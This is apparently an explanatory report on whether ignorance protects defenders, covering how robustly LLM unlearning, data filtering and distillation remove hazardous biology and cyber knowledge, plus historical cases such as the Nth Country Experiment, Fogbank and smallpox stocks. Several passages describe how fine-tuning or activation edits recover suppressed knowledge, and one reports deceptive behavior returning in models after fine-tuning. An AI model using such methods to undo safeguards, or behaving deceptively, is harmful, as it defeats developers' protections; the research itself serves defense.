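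The test can prove that knowledge remains but not that it has gone, since another method might still recover it. The results also depended on when the model had learned the facts. When Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays shortly before unlearning them, two of the three methods kept recovery below 35 percent. Deeb and Roger suspect that late additions are more superficial and easier to reverse. Experiments that use invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is.

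Łucki and colleagues compared unlearning with ordinary refusal training, which teaches a model to decline. They included a second unlearning method, NPO, which trains the model to be less likely to give the unwanted answers. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

| Version of the model | Biology questions | Biology after slight fine-tuning | General exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4 | – | 58.1 |
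| RMU | 29.9 | 62.4 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 47.4 | 52.1 |
| Refusal training | 27.9 | 57.3 | 49.7 |

RMU did the least harm to general knowledge, but almost everything it had removed could be recovered, more than after refusal training. Fine-tuning on just ten examples unrelated to the test brought the RMU model's accuracy back to 61.6 percent. Łucki and colleagues also reached 64.7 percent without changing any parameters, by altering the activations while the model ran. RMU hid knowledge better than refusal training in one comparison, where they tried to read the answers from the model's intermediate layers and got 31.8 percent right with RMU and 48.2 percent with refusal training. But an adversary who can alter the model can still recover the knowledge RMU hides.

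### Newer methods and tests

Researchers were still finding in 2026 that fine-tuning can restore knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that modest fine-tuning restored 27 percentage points of accuracy to a model treated with RMU and 30 to one treated with a later variant. Some other models recovered little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general behavior, so a low score after fine-tuning is little evidence of removal unless the model still works. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that did very well at removing invented facts, but it also reports worse results after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning used the removed facts themselves, so it partly taught them again.

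*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why unlearned knowledge returns so quickly. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along many others. The main directions carry features that many texts share, while the minor ones carry more of what is specific to each text. Unlearning mostly changes the main directions, and fine-tuning on almost any related text reverses those changes, often by more than 90 percent.

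In their simplified analysis, the share of a change that fine-tuning reverses is about 1 − e^(−csT), where s is the variance along the direction of the change, T is the number of steps and c is a constant. If fine-tuning reverses 90 percent of a change in a direction with a variance of 100, the same number of steps would reverse only 2.3 percent of a change in a direction with a variance of 1.

Xiao and colleagues therefore subtracted the main directions before computing the loss, so that unlearning acts on the minor ones. They combined this with two recent techniques from other researchers and repeated Deeb and Roger's test on an eight-billion-parameter model. The original model scored 64.0 percent on biology, 57.6 percent on cybersecurity and 65.1 percent on the general exam.

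| Subject and method | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on other removed facts | General exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| Biology, combined method | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| Cybersecurity, combined method | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

This is a large improvement, and the model's accuracy on biology questions was still close to chance after the attack. But by the same formula, an adversary who ran 100 times as many steps would also reverse 90 percent of the change in the minor direction. Xiao and colleagues reply that the adversary's data may not contain what is needed to rebuild those directions. They did not test the method against prompts designed to get around it.

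Protection can also fail abruptly. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes removing deceptive behavior, with extra training to make the removal last. Two models would have seemed safe to a developer who stopped testing after fine-tuning them on ten examples. In one, deception appeared in about 4 percent of tests at that point, but in about 84 percent after twenty-five examples. In the other, the extra training still halved the amount of deception that returned.

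Hsu and colleagues tested image classifiers that had supposedly forgotten certain photographs by altering those photographs too slightly for a person to notice. For more than 7 percent of the photographs in one standard collection, the model still recognized altered versions that a model retrained without them did not. This "residual knowledge" could help an adversary find out which photographs the developer had removed, even if the model passes every test on the originals. Hsu and colleagues reduced it with further training that penalizes such recognition. They also proved that, under certain conditions, some disagreement between the unlearned and retrained models is unavoidable unless the unlearning is exact.

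*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to mid-2026, distinguishes three levels of removal: the model stops expressing the knowledge, its internal traces of the knowledge weaken, or it becomes equivalent to a model trained without the data. Shankar and colleagues say that hazardous knowledge calls for the third level, but they found no method that reaches it.

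### Keeping knowledge out of training

Data filtering gets closer to that level, because the model never sees the material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and left documents on dangerous biology out of the training data for some of them.

The filter had two stages. An AI model first compiled a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents on dangerous biology. Any training document with at least two of these terms then went to a second, smaller model, which checked whether the document was about dangerous biology. The strictest version skipped the second stage and dropped every document with two or more terms, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

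The result was hard to measure because a model can do well on the original biology test while knowing no biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. The filtered models did no better than guessing on that version, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

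To test how long this ignorance would last, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing subject, using 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of biology papers. The models resisted throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier protections could. Another experiment compared them with models protected by circuit breaking, which suppresses knowledge by scrambling a model's processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' biology at all, because they had no suppressed knowledge to recover.

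For a determined adversary, 10,000 steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors and used 300 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the amount in the models' training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that running it longer would cost little more. They think good data would be harder to get than computing time, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce and cover only relatively harmless topics.

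Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading the summary of a particular research paper. With the summary in the prompt, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. An AI system that can search the web could find such papers itself. This matters less if the user could have found and understood the papers without the model, but a good model may explain papers that the user could not follow. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the summaries. An adversary who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summaries defeated every combination of defenses.

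O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, on the theory that an adversary would then have to correct the errors. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and more training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the test.

Filtering seems to work better for facts than for behavior. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the difference arises because a model learns precise facts from a small share of documents but can be rude without having learned any particular fact.

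The models tested were small, were not trained as chatbots, and were weaker than other open models of the same size. A more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from what remains. Several leading developers said in 2025 that they filter training data for harmful content, but none published precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

### Removable parts and fresh copies

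Filtering requires a developer to decide what to leave out before an expensive training run. To decide later, a developer could try to confine the dangerous knowledge to one part of the model and delete that part. SISA does this for individual records, since each record affects only one of the 20 models. Confining knowledge of a subject to one part of a single language model is much harder.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that methods for editing a particular part of a model assume that the knowledge can be cleanly isolated, which is only roughly true in large models. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing one name can therefore damage what a model can say about an unrelated one. A model has to represent more things than it has separate directions for, so the activations for the two names may overlap. In experiments on two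 families of models, Li and colleagues used this overlap to degrade knowledge they had not asked to remove, by requesting the deletion of other names. They also offer a repair that reverses most of the damage.

The mechanism that suppresses knowledge in a model may be easier to isolate than the knowledge itself. Łucki and colleagues traced much of the effect of RMU, an unlearning method, to 0.9 percent of the model's parameters. Disabling those parameters raised the model's biology score from 29.9 to 54.0 percent.

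Distillation doesn't require finding where a model stores the knowledge. It trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested it on models with 100 million parameters. They trained one on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on only English. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost identical outputs, even on Korean text. But when they fine-tuned both on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster.

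A third model started from random parameters and was trained to imitate the same English-only teacher. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did. Both students had the same training, so the difference in how quickly they learned Korean must have come from what was already in the bilingual model's parameters. No test based only on a model's answers can distinguish these two students.

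In practice, a developer has no ideal teacher that never saw the dangerous material. Lee and colleagues found that an unlearned model can serve instead, because the student copies the teacher's behavior but not its hidden knowledge. The teacher's unlearning still has to be good. In an experiment on arithmetic, the unlearning method RMU left the teacher with 6.8 percent accuracy on the multiplication and division it was meant to lose, and only 62 percent on the addition and subtraction it was meant to keep. Another method left the teacher with 1.3 and 80 percent accuracy, respectively, and the student trained from that teacher resisted relearning better.

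Starting from random parameters takes a lot of computing power, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. They replace each parameter θ with (1 − α)θ + αβN, where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old value to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. If α is 0.6, β is 0.1 and the noise is 0.5, a parameter of 0.8 becomes 0.32 + 0.03, or 0.35. More damage makes relearning slower but takes longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80 percent as much computing power. The developer also had to label only 0.01 percent of the training data as wanted or unwanted, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

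The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter Google model that people use in practice. The method slowed relearning of the WMDP material, but the general exam score fell by almost 5 percent, and other methods achieved a similar balance. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the short repair, which used only 0.015 percent as much text as the model's original training. Many developers already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper models, so they could add unlearning beforehand at little extra expense.

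### Which adversary each method withstands

The table lists three adversaries. The first is a user who can only ask the model questions. The second can also fine-tune the model but doesn't have the removed facts. The third can fine-tune it and has new data on the removed subject.

| Method | User | Can fine-tune | Has new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Stops ordinary questions | Fails | Fails |
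| RMU | Stops most questions | Fails | Fails |
| Xiao and colleagues' combined method | Stops ordinary questions | Mostly holds in one kind of test | Unclear |
| Unlearning, then distillation | Stops what the teacher no longer reveals | Holds on small models | Slows relearning, tested for 500 steps |
| Data filtering | Holds unless the user supplies the facts | Holds | Slows learning, tested for 10,000 steps |

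Suppression may be enough for a model that stays on its developer's servers, where users can't access the parameters and the developer can watch for suspicious questions. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may require only that information be hard enough to extract, but they add that this is difficult to check, because skilled people have worded questions that got past RMU after automated attempts failed.

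Anyone who can download the parameters belongs at least in the second column. An adversary who could read parameters perfectly would find whatever RMU had left behind without fine-tuning. A filtered model holds nothing from the documents the filter caught, though it may hold something from those it missed. Exact unlearning would give the same protection, but for a whole subject it amounts to filtering the data and retraining from scratch.

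No method can permanently stop the third adversary, because a model that was never trained on a subject can still learn it from new data. The adversary supplies the knowledge in that data instead of extracting it from the model. Filtering and distillation only force the adversary to find the data and pay for the training. The documents that a filter removes would be ideal for this training because they are already sorted by subject. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and filtering code but withheld those documents.

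## What an adversary can work out without the defender's knowledge

If an AI model's training data was filtered to leave out some biology knowledge, someone can restore that knowledge by retraining the model on new biology papers that contain it. Similarly, a defender who chooses not to know a secret stops an adversary from extracting it, but not from rediscovering it. The value of ignorance therefore depends on how much the adversary could find out alone.

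### Weighing extraction against rediscovery

A simple model, devised for this report, uses four quantities. Let p be the chance that the adversary gets the information if the defender holds it, and r the chance if the defender doesn't. The defender loses L if the adversary gets it, and gains b from holding it. A defender who holds the information expects b − pL, and one who has given it up expects −rL. Giving it up is better only if

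(p − r)L > b.

The table compares three adversaries when L is 100 and b is 20.

| Adversary | p | r | (p − r)L | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.2 | 0.05 | 15 | Hold it |
| Strong extractor | 0.9 | 0.3 | 60 | Give it up |
| Superhuman | 1 | 0.95 | 5 | Hold it |

The weak adversary probably won't get the information whether or not the defender knows it, and the superhuman one almost certainly will. In both cases the defender would give up a benefit of 20 to avoid a smaller expected loss. Ignorance is worthwhile only against the strong extractor, which is much better at getting secrets out of people than at research.

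An adversary can also research the information itself while the defender holds it. If extraction works with probability e and research independently succeeds with probability r, the adversary gets the information with probability p = e + (1 − e)r, so p − r = e(1 − r). Ignorance therefore becomes more valuable as extraction improves and less valuable as research improves. With the same L and b, ignorance is worthwhile against an adversary whose extraction always works (e = 1) only if r is below 0.8.

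A random 128-bit key keeps r close to zero against any adversary, because there are too many possible keys to try. Against the superhuman adversary, (p − r)L is then almost exactly 100, so even a defender who should keep a scientific result should give up the key. This assumes that no other copy exists and that nobody can compute the key from public information.

For most other secrets, r is hard to estimate because it depends on what someone else could discover.

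### A bomb design from open sources

The Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, directly tested whether people could rediscover weapon secrets. According to the National Security Archive (2025), in 1964 the laboratory asked two physicists with recent doctorates to design a "credible nuclear weapon" using only unclassified sources. A third joined the next year. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of which country would get the bomb next. The experiment ended in 1967, after about three person-years of work. Its conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon.

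The US government still keeps nearly all of the design and its evaluation classified, so outsiders can't check this conclusion. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that the public record supports it. In the few lines the censors left, the laboratory's reviewers wrote that their own calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' figures and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. The main evidence for the conclusion is one physicist's memory, decades later, of a senior researcher saying that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

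According to records the National Security Archive has since published, James Frank, who edited the experiment's report, told officials at briefings that the experiment had been a success, and a State Department notice described the design as workable. Both statements are brief, and Frank may have been calling the exercise a success rather than the bomb design.

Even if the design would have worked, r would be lower for a less able team. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, because the United States had revealed this by using one.

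The overseers communicated with the physicists only in writing, because the physicists could have learned from a raised eyebrow that they were on the right track. An expert who refuses to answer questions can leak information in the same way, but only if they know the answers.

An adversary that works out the design also still needs nuclear material to build a weapon. The experiment's report estimated that a country would need about $60 million for plants to make the material, plus $10 million a year and several hundred workers. The National Security Archive considers access to this material the main barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

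Keeping a bomb's design secret achieves less when the material is hard to get. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adversary has a 5 percent chance of getting the material and a 90 percent chance of working out the design. Its chance of having a bomb is 4.5 percent if it has to work out the design itself and 5 percent if somebody gives it the design. Secrecy then lowers the risk by only half a percentage point, although that still matters a lot if the bomb could destroy a city.

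### Ciphers that outlived their users

In 1809, one of Napoleon's generals received a coded letter about the positions of French and allied troops. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026) reports that the engineer Carter Church recently used GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to solve the cipher in six hours, although everyone who could have revealed the letter's contents died long ago. Church needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) reports that the model transcribed the marks from one blurry reproduction in a 1969 French Army journal and broke the code.

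Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October 2026 that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher*, by the blogger prinz (2026), reports that AI also solved German radio messages from a well-known list of 50 unsolved ciphers.

These results suggest that a long record of failure is weak evidence of a low r. Sometimes the searchers weren't good enough. A researcher at Vals AI, which evaluates AI models, spent months trying to get leading models to solve an important old cipher. None produced a verified solution until Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, did. In other cases, almost nobody had tried. Church told the news agency AFP that ciphers like the Napoleonic one often sit unattended because historians have more important problems. AI makes an attempt much less laborious,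 so it threatens secrets that were safe only because looking for them wasn't worth anyone's time.

Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to remain unbroken for years because too little relevant data exists. For example, a cipher might move every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. The message DUHQD then becomes ARENA if the reader moves each letter back 3 places, and RIVER if the shift is 12, wrapping around from A to Z. Nobody can tell from these five letters alone which word the sender meant. A longer message would usually make sense with only one shift.

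CryptoCellar's *German Army Enigma Messages* lists wartime messages that its codebreakers failed to break in 2003 and 2004, and likewise says that some were probably too short. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Breen (2026) finds that AI models do best on historical problems when the data is digitized and someone can clearly prove or disprove a solution. A defender can often control how much data is available, though not whether the adversary can check its answers. For example, sending fewer messages with one key gives a codebreaker less to work with.

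These old ciphers were all far weaker than encryption with a modern 128-bit key, so their solutions are weak evidence about the chance of breaking modern encryption. The weaknesses that two AI companies separately found in December 2026 are better evidence.

### Skills that nobody wrote down

Instructions are easy to copy, but many tasks also require tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that building nuclear weapons depends on such knowledge, so the world could partly lose the ability if design work stopped and the last designers died without training successors. Nuclear weapons would then in an important sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them later would have to reinvent them rather than copy them.

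Their evidence includes how long it took to copy the first bombs. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they say that Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design in June 1945. Soviet physicists, with Stalin's full support, took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although some of its scientists had worked on the original.

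These cases show that a description isn't enough, but they don't show how much of the delay came from missing skills. The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country that the war had devastated. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this and accept that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. Losing tacit knowledge would therefore be a better defense against a reliable arsenal than against a single crude bomb.

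The Nth Country Experiment doesn't refute their argument, because the physicists produced only a design on paper. Frank himself told officials that most technical people would find understanding much harder to transfer than blueprints. Later writers treat skill as one barrier among several. Dennis lists it alongside processing plants, money and a test site in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) describes irreversible disarmament as taking apart a whole system of materials, skills and institutions.

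A country that stops training weapons designers is erasing knowledge collectively. It can't destroy every textbook, but skills disappear as people retire. MacKenzie and Spinardi found that the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers in the 1990s, and that their number was falling fast. A mind reader could copy a skill from a designer's brain even if the designer couldn't explain it, but only while the designer was alive.

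AI weakens this defense because a model's skills, unlike a person's, are easy to copy and aren't lost to retirement. Reading the marks on a blurry scan, for example, is partly a tacit skill, but once a model has learned it, every copy of that model has it too. An AI system that runs experiments could also learn by trial and error, as human novices do, and share each result with all its copies.

But an AI system would still have to wait for the results of each attempt. Suppose a process takes a month to try, and human researchers need 100 attempts, one after another, to master it. They would need more than eight years. An AI system that learns four times as much from each attempt would still need 25 months. Running attempts in parallel helps only when one doesn't depend on the result of another. Computers broke the old ciphers so quickly partly because they can test a guess almost instantly.

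A simulation can replace some physical experiments, but somebody has to check it against reality. Wellerstein notes that American and Soviet designers calibrated their equations with thousands of nuclear tests, which an AI system could not repeat on a computer. Physical experiments are also hard to hide. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, American intelligence followed South Africa's small, covert weapons program in reasonable detail. Tacit knowledge therefore protects best where experiments are slow, hard to hide and hard to simulate.

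### Inferring what a filter removed

AI models can also make inferences from their training text, which is a problem for data filtering. A filter may remove every document that describes a hazardous method but leave others that hint at it, such as accounts of standard laboratory procedures.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can combine scattered hints. They gave five large cities meaningless names, such as City 50337 for Paris, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances between these cities and known ones. One example stated that City 50337 is 16,900 kilometers from Sydney. The examples never gave the five cities' real names, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometers away.

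A person could solve this with a globe. Each distance puts the unknown city on a circle, two circles usually cross at two points, and a third circle shows which point is right. The models named the correct city 56 percent of the time without writing out any reasoning. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked what people eat in the unknown city, they gave the correct answer a 57 percent probability on average, even when the other options came from neighboring countries.

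The models probably identified the cities during training. A model that had not trained on the examples essentially failed when Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of them in its prompt. A developer would struggle to notice this kind of inference, because no training document contains the conclusion and the model doesn't write down how it reached it.

Another test trained models on individual flips of simulated coins. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 percent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. The models weren't accurate at stating a coin's bias, but the probabilities they gave identified which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for the newer GPT-4. The models had evidently combined many pieces of weak evidence.

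The method was unreliable for more complicated patterns, and Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer dangerous facts this way. The training data also made the task easier than it would be in practice, because it included about 5,000 examples for each city and almost nothing irrelevant. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, which suggests that the ability may grow as models improve.

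Later experiments have found related abilities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that were trained to make risky choices and could then describe themselves as risky, though nobody had told them so. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to explain new data. This matters for open-weight models because an adversary can choose the new data.

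These experiments involve fairly simple facts or a model's own habits, which is far from reconstructing a technical subject. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are more direct evidence, since they did no better than guessing on the strictest biology test. Whatever hints remained in their training data were not enough for models of that size to work out the answers.

Developers who plant false information in a model face a similar risk. In the March talk *Deluding AIs*, Evans (2025) pointed out that a model might detect that a false claim contradicts other things it has learned or comes from a dubious source. Evans thought that models would probably struggle with more than two steps of such reasoning unless they wrote it out, in which case a developer could watch for it. This safeguard doesn't work for open-weight models, because an adversary can run a copy privately and let it write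 out as many steps as it needs.

### Whether a superintelligence would know anyway

People who worry about advanced AI disagree about how openly to discuss dangerous ideas, such as how a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) might extort people. One argument for openness is that silence is useless, because a superintelligence would think of the idea at once and would have read the whole internet. Criminals already use threats, so nobody needs to teach a machine to make them. On this view, silence only reduces the number of people working on a defense.

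In the model, this means that r is close to 1 and b, here the benefit of open discussion, is large, so silence is a mistake. This argument is convincing for an idea as obvious as making threats. It is also a reason to be cautious about any plan that requires a capable system to stay ignorant of how the world works.

The forum post *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* considers a plan to hide information about people from an AI system. The system might otherwise learn to predict what people would say instead of answering honestly, and hiding the information could make this harder. The post rejects the plan, partly because anything people make reveals something about how they think. It compares hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system to "security through obscurity", which is protection that fails once an attacker works out how a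 system operates. The post describes defenses that resemble a secret key as more promising.

A superintelligence can't deduce some secrets, such as a random key that no longer exists or the result of a coin toss that hasn't happened yet. Whether it can deduce other arbitrary secrets, such as where someone is hiding, depends on how many traces they leave. It needs some evidence to find a person, though a single photograph might be enough.

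Ignorance can also protect a defender even if the adversary already knows everything. A distant extortioner's threat can't influence someone who never works out what the threat is, even if a superintelligence could easily think of it.

Text about dangerous ideas might also affect what an AI system is inclined to do. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models trained on narrow examples of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, then behaved badly in many other areas. This only weakly supports silence, because those models were trained on examples of misconduct, and discussions of misconduct may have a different effect.

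The adversary could also be a criminal, a government or an AI system less capable than a superintelligence. All of these can read the same published ideas, though many would not have thought of them on their own. The defender often has to decide without knowing which adversary it will face. In the table, giving up the information changes the defender's expected payoff by −5 against the weak adversary, +40 against the strong extractor and −15 against the superhuman one. If their probabilities are 50, 30 and 20 percent, the average change is +6.5, so ignorance is worth choosing even though it lowers the expected payoff against two of the three.

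Delay can make ignorance worthwhile even when the adversary is certain to rediscover the information. Suppose the loss of 100 builds up evenly over ten years, starting when the adversary gets the information. A perfect extractor gets it immediately from a defender who holds it. If the defender has given it up and the adversary needs three years to work it out, the defender loses 70 over the same ten years instead of 100. That reduction of 30 is more than the benefit of 20 from holding the information. The two are equal when the delay is two years. If the adversary needs only a week, the reduction is about 0.2.

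Delay matters most for secrets that expire soon. If a convoy's route is sensitive for one night and an adversary needs two days to work it out, r is effectively zero. Delay also helps when the defender can use the time to remove the danger, as the two AI companies are trying to do by withholding their codebreaking methods while they change their own encryption.

Publishing an idea can't be undone, so uncertainty about r favors waiting, provided that the people who need to build a defense can discuss the idea privately in the meantime.

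## What the defender loses by not knowing

People who discuss a dangerous idea in private to build a defense against it know what an extractor wants to learn. If they avoid the idea, they have nothing to reveal, but they also can't build the defense. For example, a software company that never looks for flaws in its product can't reveal them under questioning, but it can't fix them either.

A defender who doesn't know what an attack looks like may also fail to notice one. The guard in the two-vault example could end up at the wrong vault, and the 9/11 Commission described agencies that held the relevant facts without connecting them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give an example from AI. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, partly because such a model can help detect them. When the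 team discarded every article that its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of the new articles. An attacker with a copy of the detector can filter articles the same way. This gave the team a reason not to share it freely, but an adversary who can read the defender's machines gets a copy anyway.

Defenders may also later need knowledge they have given up. Recovering it can be slow and expensive, even for a government that once used it routinely.

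### Relearning how to make Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a material in some American nuclear warheads. Its composition and purpose are secret. A plant in Tennessee made it until about 1989, and the government later dismantled the production line, keeping only a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, decided to make more of it to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office.

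The NNSA recognized the danger and planned to open a new plant early, practice in the pilot plant and develop a substitute material. But it opened the new plant a year late, diverted money from the pilot plant and put off the substitute until 2007. In March of that year it found problems with the final batches of Fogbank, and an emergency effort to fix them failed. The first refurbished warhead was a year late. The NNSA spent an extra $69 million: $22 million on the production problems, $23 million on the substitute and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant ready while it waited.

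TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, citing a journal from the Los Alamos laboratory, reports that the NNSA reconstructed the process from old records but produced Fogbank that was purer than the original. The warheads needed the original level of impurity, so the NNSA had to change the process to make the material less pure. The people who wrote the records had evidently not explained that the impurity mattered.

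The NNSA says it "did not lose the recipe" and had only the usual trouble of starting a complex process, which retirements made worse (answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK*, 2009). GAO puts much of the blame on management, since the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the delay to the warheads. Forgetting therefore accounts for only part of the $69 million, although that figure excludes the cost of the new plant.

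MacKenzie and Spinardi expected the loss of skills to slow down anyone who wanted nuclear weapons again, and the Fogbank case suggests that it would slow down the former owner too. The NNSA at least had some records and a pilot plant. A defender who destroys a secret to keep it from an extractor has to destroy any such records and equipment as well.

### The last stocks of smallpox virus

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). A vaccination campaign wiped it out, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980. Two government laboratories, in Atlanta and near Novosibirsk, Russia, still keep the virus frozen. Because countries have stopped vaccinating the public, a new outbreak could be devastating. Scientists and officials have argued for more than four decades about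 whether to destroy the stocks.

Those who favor destroying the smallpox stocks argue that the virus could escape or reach people who would misuse it, and that researchers don't need it. Kreeger's *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists* reports that a ten-member WHO committee agreed on this unanimously in 1994. Manufacturers make the vaccine from vaccinia, a related virus, so they don't need smallpox, and researchers already have its full genetic sequence. A 2010 review for WHO concluded that the stocks served no essential public health purpose. *Smallpox eradication*, a commentary from the activist network People's Health Movement, adds that inspectors keep finding things to improve at the two laboratories, so some risk remains there.

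Those who want to keep the virus argue that the research is unfinished. Grant, in *Researchers*, describes an appeal along these lines by three scientists led by Inger Damon of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which runs the Atlanta laboratory. That interest doesn't make them wrong, and WHO's advisers have partly agreed with them. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) gives the advisers' views on each kind of research:

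| Research | Do scientists still need live smallpox virus? |
|---|---|
| Safer vaccines | Most advisers said no, apart from studies already approved |
| Diagnostic tests | The advisers disagreed |
| Antiviral drugs | Most advisers said yes |

US regulators had approved the first smallpox drug, tecovirimat, in July 2018. The advisers wanted a second drug that works differently, which would matter if the virus became resistant to the first.

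Supporters of keeping the stocks also point out that other samples may exist. In June 2014, staff at a facility in Maryland found 16 old vials, six of which held live smallpox virus, including a previously unknown strain. WHO had these destroyed in front of witnesses. The discovery is a good reason to keep drugs and tests ready, but it also supports the case for destruction, because it shows that laboratories can lose track of what they hold.

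The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, decided in 1996 and again in 1999 that the smallpox virus stocks should be destroyed. Its *Smallpox eradication* (2002) then allowed "further, temporary, retention" because the research would not be finished that year. In 2011, after two days of heated debate, the Assembly reaffirmed the goal of destruction but put it off for another three years. KFF, a health policy organization, reports that the United States and Russia led the campaign to keep the virus, while Iran led the countries that wanted it destroyed.

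According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the advisers now agree that the two laboratories should keep the smallpox virus, and the World Health Assembly endorsed this in 2024. The Assembly plans to review the question in 2029 or sooner. One reason for keeping the virus is mpox, a related disease that spread to about 110 countries from 2022, many of which used vaccines and drugs developed for smallpox.

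### How synthesis changed the case

In 2016, WHO's advisers learned that researchers had built horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from synthetic DNA. A separate expert group had already concluded in 2015 that the risk of smallpox returning had increased. Recreating the smallpox virus would still require deliberate laboratory work, according to Gavi's *Can an ancient virus be brought back to life?* (2026). WHO's rules forbid any attempt to recreate it and bar every laboratory except the two repositories from holding more than 20 percent of its DNA, but WHO depends on national governments to enforce them.

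Destroying the vials would therefore no longer guarantee that the virus was gone, but it could still reduce the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2 percent chance that somebody steals the virus from a repository and an independent 1 percent chance that somebody makes it. The chance that an attacker gets it either way is about 3 percent, and destroying the stocks cuts this to 1 percent. Even if the chance of synthesis were 50 percent, destruction would still reduce the total by one percentage point. The benefit disappears only if synthesis is nearly certain to succeed, or if the people who would have stolen the virus would make it instead.

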